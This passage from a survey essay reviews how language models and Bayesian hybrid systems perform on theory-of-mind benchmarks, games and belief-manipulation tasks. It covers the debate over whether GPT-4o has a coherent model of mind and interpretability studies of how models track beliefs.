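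With a weak language model, adding the Bayesian calculation can lower accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 48.3% on MuMA-ToM when it answers directly and 37.8% as part of AutoToM. PIP-ToM raises the same model to 85.1%, partly through rules its designers wrote for particular kinds of question. Liao and colleagues say that new kinds of mental state may need new rules, so PIP-ToM still requires some of the hand-building that hybrids were meant to avoid.

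### Cost, and stronger language models

Answering a question directly takes one request to a language model. The first version of AutoToM made about 30 requests per question on average and used 11,300 tokens. When it had to consider every time step on MMToM-QA, it made 117 requests. PIP-ToM with GPT-4o uses about 7,000 tokens per question on MMToM-QA and 19,000 on MuMA-ToM. The extra computation matters more for a robot that has to update its beliefs after every move than for a system that answers a single question.

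Most of the results above are from GPT-4o or older models and are now mainly of historical interest. Liao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model:

| Type of question | People | GPT-4o alone | PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 alone | PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs | 98.9% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 89.7% | 98.0% |
| MuMA-ToM: social goals | 94.4% | 57.0% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
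| MuMA-ToM: beliefs about goals | 87.1% | 48.3% | 96.7% | 82.0% | 96.7% |
| MMToM-QA: beliefs | 97.5% | 55.7% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| MMToM-QA: goals | 88.5% | 32.3% | 90.3% | 49.7% | 91.3% |

PIP-ToM's average gain fell from 29 percentage points to 9 on MuMA-ToM, and from 51 to 22 on MMToM-QA. On MMToM-QA, the gain almost disappeared for questions about beliefs but is still 42 points for questions about goals, because GPT-5.4 alone does no better than chance on those. Social goals are the only question type on which PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 still scores clearly below people.

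PIP-ToM matches the official answers more often than people do on three types of question. Software generated the stories and questions for both benchmarks, and real people may behave less predictably than the characters in them, so this result does not necessarily mean that PIP-ToM is better than humans at inferring real people's mental states.

Language models that reason at length before answering had already narrowed the gap in 2025. According to Papernotes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the later version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 82.6% on MuMA-ToM without a Bayesian model, slightly above AutoToM's 81.4%. But on MMToM-QA, Gemini scored only 54%, compared with AutoToM's 83%. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, so the remaining gap on goal questions may now be smaller.

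## How language models perform on mental-state tasks

A single score for theory of mind can be misleading, because a language model may be good at one mental-state task and poor at another. GPT-5.4, for example, performed differently on MMToM-QA's belief and goal questions. Sally's story could be used to test four different tasks: reporting where Sally thinks the marble is, reporting where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is, predicting which container Sally will open, and acting on Sally's belief, for example by moving the marble while she is out of the room.

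### The early dispute

In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for the later version of the study. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to such tasks. In one standard version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn and should not be fooled. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed after changes like this one.

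Language models may fail these tasks because they miss what a change to the story implies, rather than because they reason badly about beliefs. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the failures disappeared when the story spelled out the implication, such as that a person looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside. An explicit model must also include such facts. Bolander's logic would give the right answer only if the modeller had written down that the bag is transparent and that people can see through it.

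GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models that reason before answering are less brittle.

### False beliefs in 41 open models

How much of this ability can a model get just from learning to predict text? Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. In each of 192 short passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character sees the move in half of the passages and misses it in the other half. The passage then breaks off, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers calculate

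log odds = ln P(original place) − ln P(new place)

from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible endings. The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model that always favoured the original place, or the place the passage mentioned last, would be right half the time.

The 41 models were right 56.4% of the time on average. The best, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher, but the amount of training text made no significant difference. In 14 of the models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen.

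Trott and colleagues left out the leading laboratories' closed models, so these figures don't indicate what the best models of 2026 can do. They are more useful for measuring what fairly small models learn from text.

Both people and models also chose the original place more often when the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false. This effect was about as large in people as in the average model. But whether John had seen the move affected people more than any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could explain people's response to "thinks", but not all of their response to what John saw.

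### What "know" and "think" reveal about a speaker

If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to infer that Paul himself is sure that Julian does. The inference is weaker if he asks "Does John think that Julian dances salsa?" Pan and Bergen compared three GPT models with a version of the rational speech act model on these inferences. Each question came with a fact that made the claim more or less plausible, such as that Julian is Cuban or that he is German. The answer was a rating from 0 to 1 of how certain Paul was that the claim was true.

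The speech act model's predictions depend on why Paul would choose this question over four alternatives, such as the same question with "think" or simply "Does Julian dance salsa?", and on how plausible the claim was beforehand. They fitted people's ratings best, scoring 222 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5. Combining the speech act model's predictions with those of any GPT model improved on the fit of the GPT model alone, but not on that of the speech act model alone.

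The average errors give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Difference from people's ratings for "know" | Difference for "think" |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act model | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.28 | −0.16 |

GPT-4 came closest to people on "know", where the speech act model gave too much weight to plausibility. On "think", every model's ratings were far from people's on average, but the speech act model correctly predicted how much people's ratings would rise with plausibility, while the GPT models underestimated the rise. The measure of fit corrects for a constant error, so the speech act model's score reflects this correct prediction but not the fact that it rated everything too high.

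Researchers also gave the speech act model more information than the GPT models. They listed its alternatives, specified what each verb means, and fitted three parameters to people's ratings for these two verbs. The GPT models received only the fact and the question, and they rated 20 verbs, including these two. Pan and Bergen's results support the claim that a fitted model with explicit representations of belief predicted people's ratings better than three language models from 2024 or earlier. This claim is narrower than their suggestion that such representations might be necessary for human-like inferences.

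### Higher orders

Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions rarely depend on four separate events. You et al. also found that in 85% of them, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. A model that loses track of one of the names may therefore still answer correctly.

Scores on Hi-ToM are high but vary between studies. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) tests RecToM, a method that reconstructs the story from one character's perspective inside another's. With Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, it scored at least 97.5% at every order of belief. GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 79% using a version of the method adapted by You and colleagues. The two studies selected different questions, and You and colleagues found some inconsistent labels in the benchmarks they checked, so the gap may have little to do with the models.

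Their own benchmark, HopToM, makes every layer of a question depend on a different event. The chocolate story contains a second-order example. Mary's own belief about the chocolate comes from moving it to the box, while her belief about John's belief comes from his having put it in the drawer. "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?" therefore has two layers that depend on two events. HopToM has 200 questions at each order, with no list of answers to choose from. When the models answered directly, their scores were:

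| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33% | 42.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14% |

Reasoning step by step helped somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Sol reached 42% at fourth order and 44% at fifth on the half of the benchmark written as stories instead of dialogues. When models got a nested question wrong, they often relied on the evidence for a shorter chain of believers. Two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, which may come from another shortcut. The deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location has a good chance of being right.

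An explicit program can answer these questions perfectly if it has the right records. The solver by You and colleagues needs a record, for every event, of where the object was, who found out, who knew that they had found out, and whose own belief changed. To work out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, it searches backwards for the latest event that Amy believes Ben believes Carol knows about.

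When GPT-6 Sol wrote the records and the solver worked out the answers from them, accuracy on the stories was 76% at fourth order and 90% at fifth. The solver applies its rule exactly, so most of the remaining errors must come from the records. The solver has an advantage on this benchmark because the correct answers follow the same rule. On Hi-ToM, which other researchers designed, the solver improved GPT-6 Sol's score only from 80% to 82%.

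### From a belief to an action

A language model may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark, tests this with three questions about each story. For example, if Sally takes a carton of sour milk off the shelf and walks to the till, the questions are whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay.

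*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what a character knew, but only 28.9% about what the character would do and 26.2% about whether the character's behavior was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama seems to have predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do.

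Most of the improvement came from reminding the model of the character's mental state, which raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Briefly training it on answered questions about similar stories raised the score to 37.1%, and combining the two raised it to 69.7%. Putting answered examples in the prompt raised the behaviour score to 66% but lowered the score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable to 14%. So Llama could often predict an action when given the belief behind it, but this did not make it better at judging whether the action was reasonable.

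The other two models were also small, and all three had a gap of 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM. On DynToM, which tests understanding of how mental states change over time, one of them scored 7 points higher on the applied questions than on those that only required identifying a mental state.

This gap could not arise in an explicit model like BToM, where the world affects a person's action only through what the person believes. Suppose fresh milk is worth 2 to Sally, sour milk is worth −10, and leaving without milk is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 98% chance that the milk is fresh, buying it has an expected utility of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.76. With β = 1, she buys it 85% of the time, even if it is actually sour. But someone has to build into the model that shoppers can't taste milk through a carton and that milk in shops is usually fresh, whereas Llama gets this part right almost every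 time.

### Bringing a belief about

In most tests, the respondent reports what the characters in a story believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) instead told a language model what the characters should end up believing, and the model had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where the marble is, it could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box.

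The 600 tasks consisted of 120 goals, each in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals were second order, such as making Anne believe that Sally believes something, and some combined several beliefs. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions, and a model passed only if it answered all of them correctly. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the models' success rates were:

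| Model | Bringing the beliefs about | Answering the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions but much worse than GPT-5 at acting. For GPT-5, the two abilities were only weakly related. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

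Forty people also completed 15 tasks each. Their success rate was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, though not significantly different from Claude's. True beliefs were easier for both people and models to bring about than false ones, because creating a false belief also requires controlling what the character doesn't see. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety, since harmful uses are more likely to involve false beliefs. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, so it may not last.

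An explicit planner would suit these tasks well. The test software already tracks what each character has seen and believes, and a planner with the same rules could try sequences of actions until one achieved every goal. The planner would need the rules and goals in a formal language, and it would depend on the characters doing what they are told, as they always do in these tasks.

### Games against an opponent that adapts

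A model that plays a game against another agent has to infer the agent's beliefs from its moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. Players took the employee's role for 150 rounds against a program that learned from their choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect their expectations.

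The researchers ran each language model 49 to 100 times and compared the results with those of 67 people. In a second condition, the model first predicted the employer's choice, and its move was the best response to that prediction. The table gives average payoffs per round, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | |
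| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Predicting first helped all three models that tried it, but better predictions can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek and Gemini earned much more even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds, so an employer that learned from its choices would have inspected nearly every time. Predicting first made DeepSeek vary its choices, and being less predictable may explain much of its gain.

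The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did slightly better, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. Sohail and colleagues used each player's choices to estimate what level the player thought its opponent was. GPT-5's choices mostly fitted reasoning one level above the opponent's, against all three programs. People's choices clearly fitted this pattern only against the level-0 program.

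These estimates leave out almost half the trials, in which no level was clearly favoured. Players who adapted more accurately did not earn significantly more in any group. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the language models' prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had to choose within three seconds and rely on memory.

### Winning without modelling the opponent

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a simpler game to separate success from understanding. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two places. The seeker wins a point if the two choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The opponents are programs whose beliefs and probabilities the researchers can read at every step.

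A player can do well in this game with a poor estimate of what the opponent will do. If the opponent will go left with probability 0.6, a seeker who estimates 0.51 and one who estimates 0.99 will both go left. A player can also do well by exploiting an opponent's habit. One version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, trained by trial and error, earned 38 points as seeker against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. It earned only 1 point against a level-2 opponent and lost about 9 against GPT-5.4.

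Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4's understanding of the opponent on recorded games:

- **With the opponent's rules:** GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's probabilities almost exactly at 96% of the steps.
- **With only the history of moves:** its estimates of what the opponent believed were typically off by 16 percentage points. Always answering "50%" would have given a typical error of 11 points.
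- **With the opponent's true belief:** it chose the best move 96% of the time, compared with 67% when it relied on its own estimate of that belief.

The last result comes from only 54 decisions. Using a correct belief is easy here, because if a hider expects the seeker to go left, the hider will probably go right, so the seeker should go right too. Inferring the belief is harder, and Qwen also had difficulty with this after training on examples of good moves. Its results against the level-2 opponent improved in both roles, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than a constant guess.

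An explicit model can recover the opponent's beliefs from the game history if it also has the opponent's exact rule and starting state. Xie and colleagues confirmed this by replaying the games with the true rule. Without that information, a Bayesian player would need a list of possible opponents, and several might fit the same moves. The difficulty of the problem therefore partly explains GPT-5.4's poor estimates, but it doesn't explain why they were worse than a constant guess.

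### Objections to the tests

One objection is that models may have seen the tests during training. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks in one well-known study that used published tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that it scored about 10 points below people on every task in a set that other researchers wrote from scratch. Kosinski used new stories for this reason, and so did an earlier study of GPT-3, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). Trott and colleagues reused that study's passages, which were no longer new by 2026. New stories prevent a model from recalling an answer, but it can still recognise the familiar plot and name the first location. Matched stories in which the character sees the object being moved are a better safeguard, because the familiar answer is then wrong.

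Models may also respond to surface details. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the same goals should be equally hard in a hotel and at a wedding reception, but GPT-5's success rate on false-belief tasks typically varied by about 4 percentage points between settings, compared with 2 for people. This suggests that models rely more than people do on associations with particular words and places, though the variation is too small to explain a success rate of 80%.

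People take shortcuts too. You and colleagues gave some of their questions to a small group of people, who scored 6.7% on fourth-order questions that needed four separate events and 41.7% on those that allowed a shortcut. GPT-6 Sol's 32.5% looks poor on its own but impressive next to 6.7%, though the participants could not reread the stories, while the model had the whole text available. In Slater and colleagues' study, the participants used a click-and-drag interface, and they were not a random sample because they had already passed two simple tasks. Anyone who claims that a model is above or below "human level" on these tests should specify which humans were tested and what they were allowed to do.

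The most basic objection is that a test can be valid for people but not for language models. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* describes two ways to interpret a pass. Researchers can credit the model with implicitly representing beliefs, as they often do with infants and animals, or they can conclude that the false-belief task does not measure this ability. They do not have to choose between these interpretations based on one task. Xie and colleagues recommend games in which an agent that tracks beliefs would make different moves from one that follows simple habits. In the hide-and-seek game, the two would often make the same move.

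## Whether language models use a causal model of the mind

BToM uses the same assumptions to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. A language model can answer both kinds of question, but it might have learned to answer them separately. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that no single model of the mind lies behind GPT-4o's answers:

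1. A theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.
2. Anyone who uses such a model will give answers that are coherent (beliefs, desires and costs combine in a systematic way), abstract (the same principles apply whatever the situation) and consistent (predictions of actions fit inferences about mental states).
3. GPT-4o's answers are fairly coherent, but they are neither abstract nor consistent.
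4. Therefore GPT-4o does not have a theory of mind.

The model in premise 2 doesn't have to be correct. If a respondent thought that people seek out food they dislike, their model could still be abstract and consistent, as long as they applied that idea everywhere.

### ContainerWorld and MovieWorld

In ContainerWorld, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. John has a belief, possibly false, about what each one contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. For each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container John would choose and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

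They compared these answers with several rule-based models. In the full model, John crosses the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket does. That is true in 36 of the 243 combinations, so always answering "box" would agree with the full model 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers fitted the full model better than they fitted "always the box", so it sometimes correctly predicted that John would cross the room.

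MovieWorld has the same structure. Alex is at a film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and waiting takes the place of walking. Every question in ContainerWorld has an exact counterpart here. GPT-4o's answers again fitted the full model best, though less closely, and they often differed from its answers to the matching questions about fruit:

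| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires, from the action | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency in two ways. In the strict test, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions of actions and compared the result with the mental states it inferred when they asked directly. In the lenient test, they fed each inferred mental state back to GPT-4o and checked whether it predicted the action it had explained. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for MovieWorld. On the strict test, the correlation was 0.57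 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. On the lenient test, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time for desires, 81% for beliefs and 89% for both together.

These runs from November 2024 used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on any of them. The method also requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which ruled out models such as Claude 3.5. The results therefore support a conclusion only about GPT-4o, not about language models in general.

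*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models, using real conversations about counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Most of the 14 models tested could infer what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. But when the models saw only a description of the speaker's mental state and had to pick the right continuation from four, most did no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring about 83%, and giving its reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by up to 76 points. This second task is unusual because people rarely have to predict a conversation without having heard any of it, and Yadav and colleagues dropped almost half the items after human checking. Still, Gemini's score is a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's weaknesses are permanent.

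*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similarly encouraging result on a related question. It finds that attributing beliefs to highly capable language models helps to predict those models' own choices, at least in simple decision problems.

### What else could lower the scores

The wording of the questions may explain part of the 0.48. The earlier version of the study asked which container John *would* take fruit from, but which screening Alex *should* go to. If Alex likes only romances and mistakes the first film for one, he would go to it, even though he should wait for the second film, which is a romance.

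A respondent who predicted from John's beliefs in one world and advised Alex from the facts in the other would give different answers in 56 of the 243 cases, and the correlation would be only 0.09. GPT-4o can't have done this throughout, because the full model, which uses beliefs, fitted its MovieWorld answers best. But the next best fit was a model that leaves beliefs out, as expected if GPT-4o sometimes gave advice. If the later version kept this wording, 0.48 may understate how similarly GPT-4o treats the two worlds.

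A difference in costs explains much less. Suppose each man values something he likes at 4, the walk costs 1 and the wait costs 3.5. With softmax choice and β = 1, John goes to the basket 95% of the time if only the basket has fruit he likes, while Alex waits 62% of the time in the matching case. But across all the combinations, the two sets of probabilities would still have a correlation of 0.96.

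The lenient consistency test has a different problem. Muchovej and colleagues expected a consistent respondent to score close to 100%, but some of their questions describe actions that the full model cannot explain. If John likes both fruits, for example, no belief would make him walk past the box. The full model could therefore score at most 83% when inferring beliefs and 72% when inferring desires. These are not exact limits for GPT-4o, because its own predictions differ from the full model's, but its scores of 81% and 84% look fairly good in comparison. Random guessing would score 50%, because every situation appears once with each action.

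The strict test's formula, as given in the earlier version, treats all beliefs as equally likely before the action. But the prompts also included the containers' actual contents, and GPT-4o may have given a higher prior probability to John knowing them. That prior would be reasonable, and a respondent who used it could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still do badly on this test. It might also explain why the belief inferences matched so well across the two worlds, since inferring his beliefs from the facts gives the same answer in both.

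None of this explains the correlation of 0.18 for desires, which is the study's best evidence that GPT-4o treated the two worlds differently. The abstractness part of Premise 3 is therefore better supported than the consistency part.

### Would people pass?

Nobody gave these questions to people. The full model represents how people are supposed to reason, so the study doesn't show how consistent people are.

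Other research suggests that people's theory of mind is patchy. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of tasks to preschoolers, older children and adults. At every age, how well someone did on one task only weakly predicted how well they did on another.

This supports GPT-4o less than it may seem to, because Warnell and Redcay's correlations compare people with one another, whereas Muchovej and colleagues' compare one respondent's answers to matching questions. If every adult answered all the questions about fruit and films correctly, apart from a few random slips, each person would be almost perfectly consistent. Yet people's scores on the fruit questions would not predict their scores on the film questions, because those scores would differ between people only by chance.

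There is also some evidence that people allow for alternative causes better when reasoning from effects to causes than from causes to effects, according to studies cited in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*. These studies concern causes in general, but they cast doubt on perfect agreement between prediction and inference as a standard for people. Testing human participants on both worlds would be cheap and would show what score to expect.

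### Does a theory of mind have to be one model?

Premise 1 is one side of an old dispute. Gordon, who defends the simulation view, asks why a system would need a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. Someone who predicts what John will do by imagining themselves next to the box has no theory of John, but may still understand him.

GPT-4o's low correlation for desires counts against a single simulator almost as much as against a single theory. On the simulation view, a person who uses their own planning to predict John would presumably use it to predict Alex too, so their answers about the two should also match.

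A more serious difficulty is that theory of mind may have several parts. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* (Dowker and Frye, 2025) describes continuing disagreement about whether it is a single ability and how far it depends on others, such as language. If people track beliefs with one mechanism and desires with another, a respondent could be good at transferring the first and bad at transferring the second. GPT-4o's correlations of 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires fit this pattern, although the belief figure has the simpler explanation given above. Muchovej and colleagues can reply that by theory of mind they mean a unified theory. Their argument then works, but its conclusion is narrower, because GPT-4o might lack a unified theory and still represent what people believe.

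### Being Bayesian without explicit variables

The behavioural tests also can't show how a respondent produces its answers. A respondent with a correct causal model may still be inconsistent because inference is difficult, like Zoe when she imagines Ali's evening only once before choosing a bar.

A system could also pass every test without modelling anyone. A table with the correct answer to every question in both worlds would do so. Language models differ from such a table because they also answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance. But a network could learn to produce a good estimate of a person's beliefs directly from a description of their action, much as ToMnet learned to predict agents without a built-in planner. If the network also learned to predict actions accurately, its answers about beliefs and actions would agree, because both would be close to the truth. Such a network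 would be approximately Bayesian, though it might have no part that corresponds to a prior or a likelihood.

Someone who asks an assistant what a colleague wants, and then what the colleague will do, still needs the two answers to be consistent. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a shared model of the colleague's mind makes them consistent.

### Tracking who believes what

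A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations that two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, produced while processing false-belief stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was true.

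A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Later studies therefore rely mainly on interventions. Researchers run a model on two stories, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mostly with Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The second story uses new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so the right answer is tea, the drink mentioned first.

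Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of the last token before the answer from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, Llama answered "tea", so the activations there already contained the answer. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, Llama answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the activations must have carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which Llama then looked up in the story it was reading.

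In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model labels each character, object and drink by its order in the story and stores the character's and object's labels with the drink. When a question mentions a character and an object, the model uses their labels to find the right drink. If the story states that this character can see another, a further lookback brings in information about what the other character did.

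The results were similar in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But the experiments used only stories whose questions the models had answered correctly, so they don't explain why the models sometimes fail. The stories had two characters and stated outright who could see whom. With only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves.

### Belief and reality

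If Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, a model has to distinguish her belief from the cup's real colour. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where this happens in versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

They first found a small part of the activations, the "value slot", that controls which colour the model gives as Anna's belief. Changing the slot from blue to red changed the answer. But the slot also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, and did so 87% to 95% as effectively as a part that Steele and colleagues had found specifically for reality. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking it as a belief.

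The distinction between belief and reality appears at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. When they copied in a small part of the activations from a passage about somebody's belief about another object of a different colour, the model switched in every case from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It never gave the colour from the other passage, so the copied activations made the model answer from the belief and did not carry a particular colour. A separate router made it answer from reality. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

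The study also shows why probes can mislead. A probe on one of the Qwen models identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Yet changing the value slot at that word affected answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally.

The passages were short and followed a few templates, and Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict actions from beliefs. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to other departures from present reality, including fiction, counterfactuals and other times. If the models use the same format for all of these, the format is not specific to minds.

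### Beliefs, photographs and Python

One way to test this is with Zaitchik's photograph story, in which a picture shows an object where it used to be. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, if `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

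Sahin and colleagues copied the output of each of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads from one prompt to another and measured the effect on the answer. They found two largely separate groups of heads. The first group, in the middle layers, responds to whether a belief, photograph or variable differs from the current state, and the second, in later layers, retrieves the answer. The pattern of effects across the first group was similar in the belief, photograph and variable tasks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87.

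They then took the average difference in those heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added it while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other location slightly more strongly than the difference from belief stories did. The difference from Python programs had 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on Python, so the model uses shared machinery for these tasks but does not seem to use it in the same way for each.

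This contrasts with a common interpretation of brain scans. The right temporoparietal junction is more active when people reason about false beliefs than about false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has mechanisms specialised for reasoning about minds, though others dispute that interpretation.

Sahin and colleagues used two models, three kinds of story and two possible answers to each question. They didn't test nested beliefs or beliefs that change several times, and they may have missed heads that are specific to beliefs. Their results fit well with lookbacks, since the earlier heads could determine whether the old value or the current one is needed, and a lookback could then fetch it.

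*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for studying how other models work, does report heads that are specific to belief. It describes separate heads for personal and attributed belief in the Pythia models, and reproduces the finding in OLMo. Disabling these heads impaired the corresponding abilities. But the study compared only kinds of belief and knowledge of the world, so the heads for attributed belief might also respond to photographs.

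Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether language models use the same mechanisms for different social tasks. Across 48 open models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on tasks about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted accuracy on those tasks better than two tests of general language ability did. Experiments on the models' internal units gave some further support for shared mechanisms, though Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Their result makes it less likely that models learn every social task separately, but the shared mechanisms could still be general ones of the kind Sahin and colleagues found.

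### A specialised language or general machinery?

Chandra and colleagues give the clearest account of what a specialised theory of mind might be, by separating the theory from the models people build with it. BToM's food-truck program mixes the theory's assumptions about rational choice with facts about walls and parking spots that aren't part of the theory. They see the theory as more like a programming language than a particular program. SQL, a language for searching databases, has no built-in knowledge of apartments, but a programmer can supply a table of apartments and search it. Similarly, Memo has rules about agents and their choices, and the programmer supplies the map.

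ContainerWorld and MovieWorld would then be two short programs in the same language. If a respondent answers them differently, it may lack the language, or it may have written the wrong program for one of them, for example by advising Alex instead of predicting him. Correlations between the answers can't distinguish these explanations.

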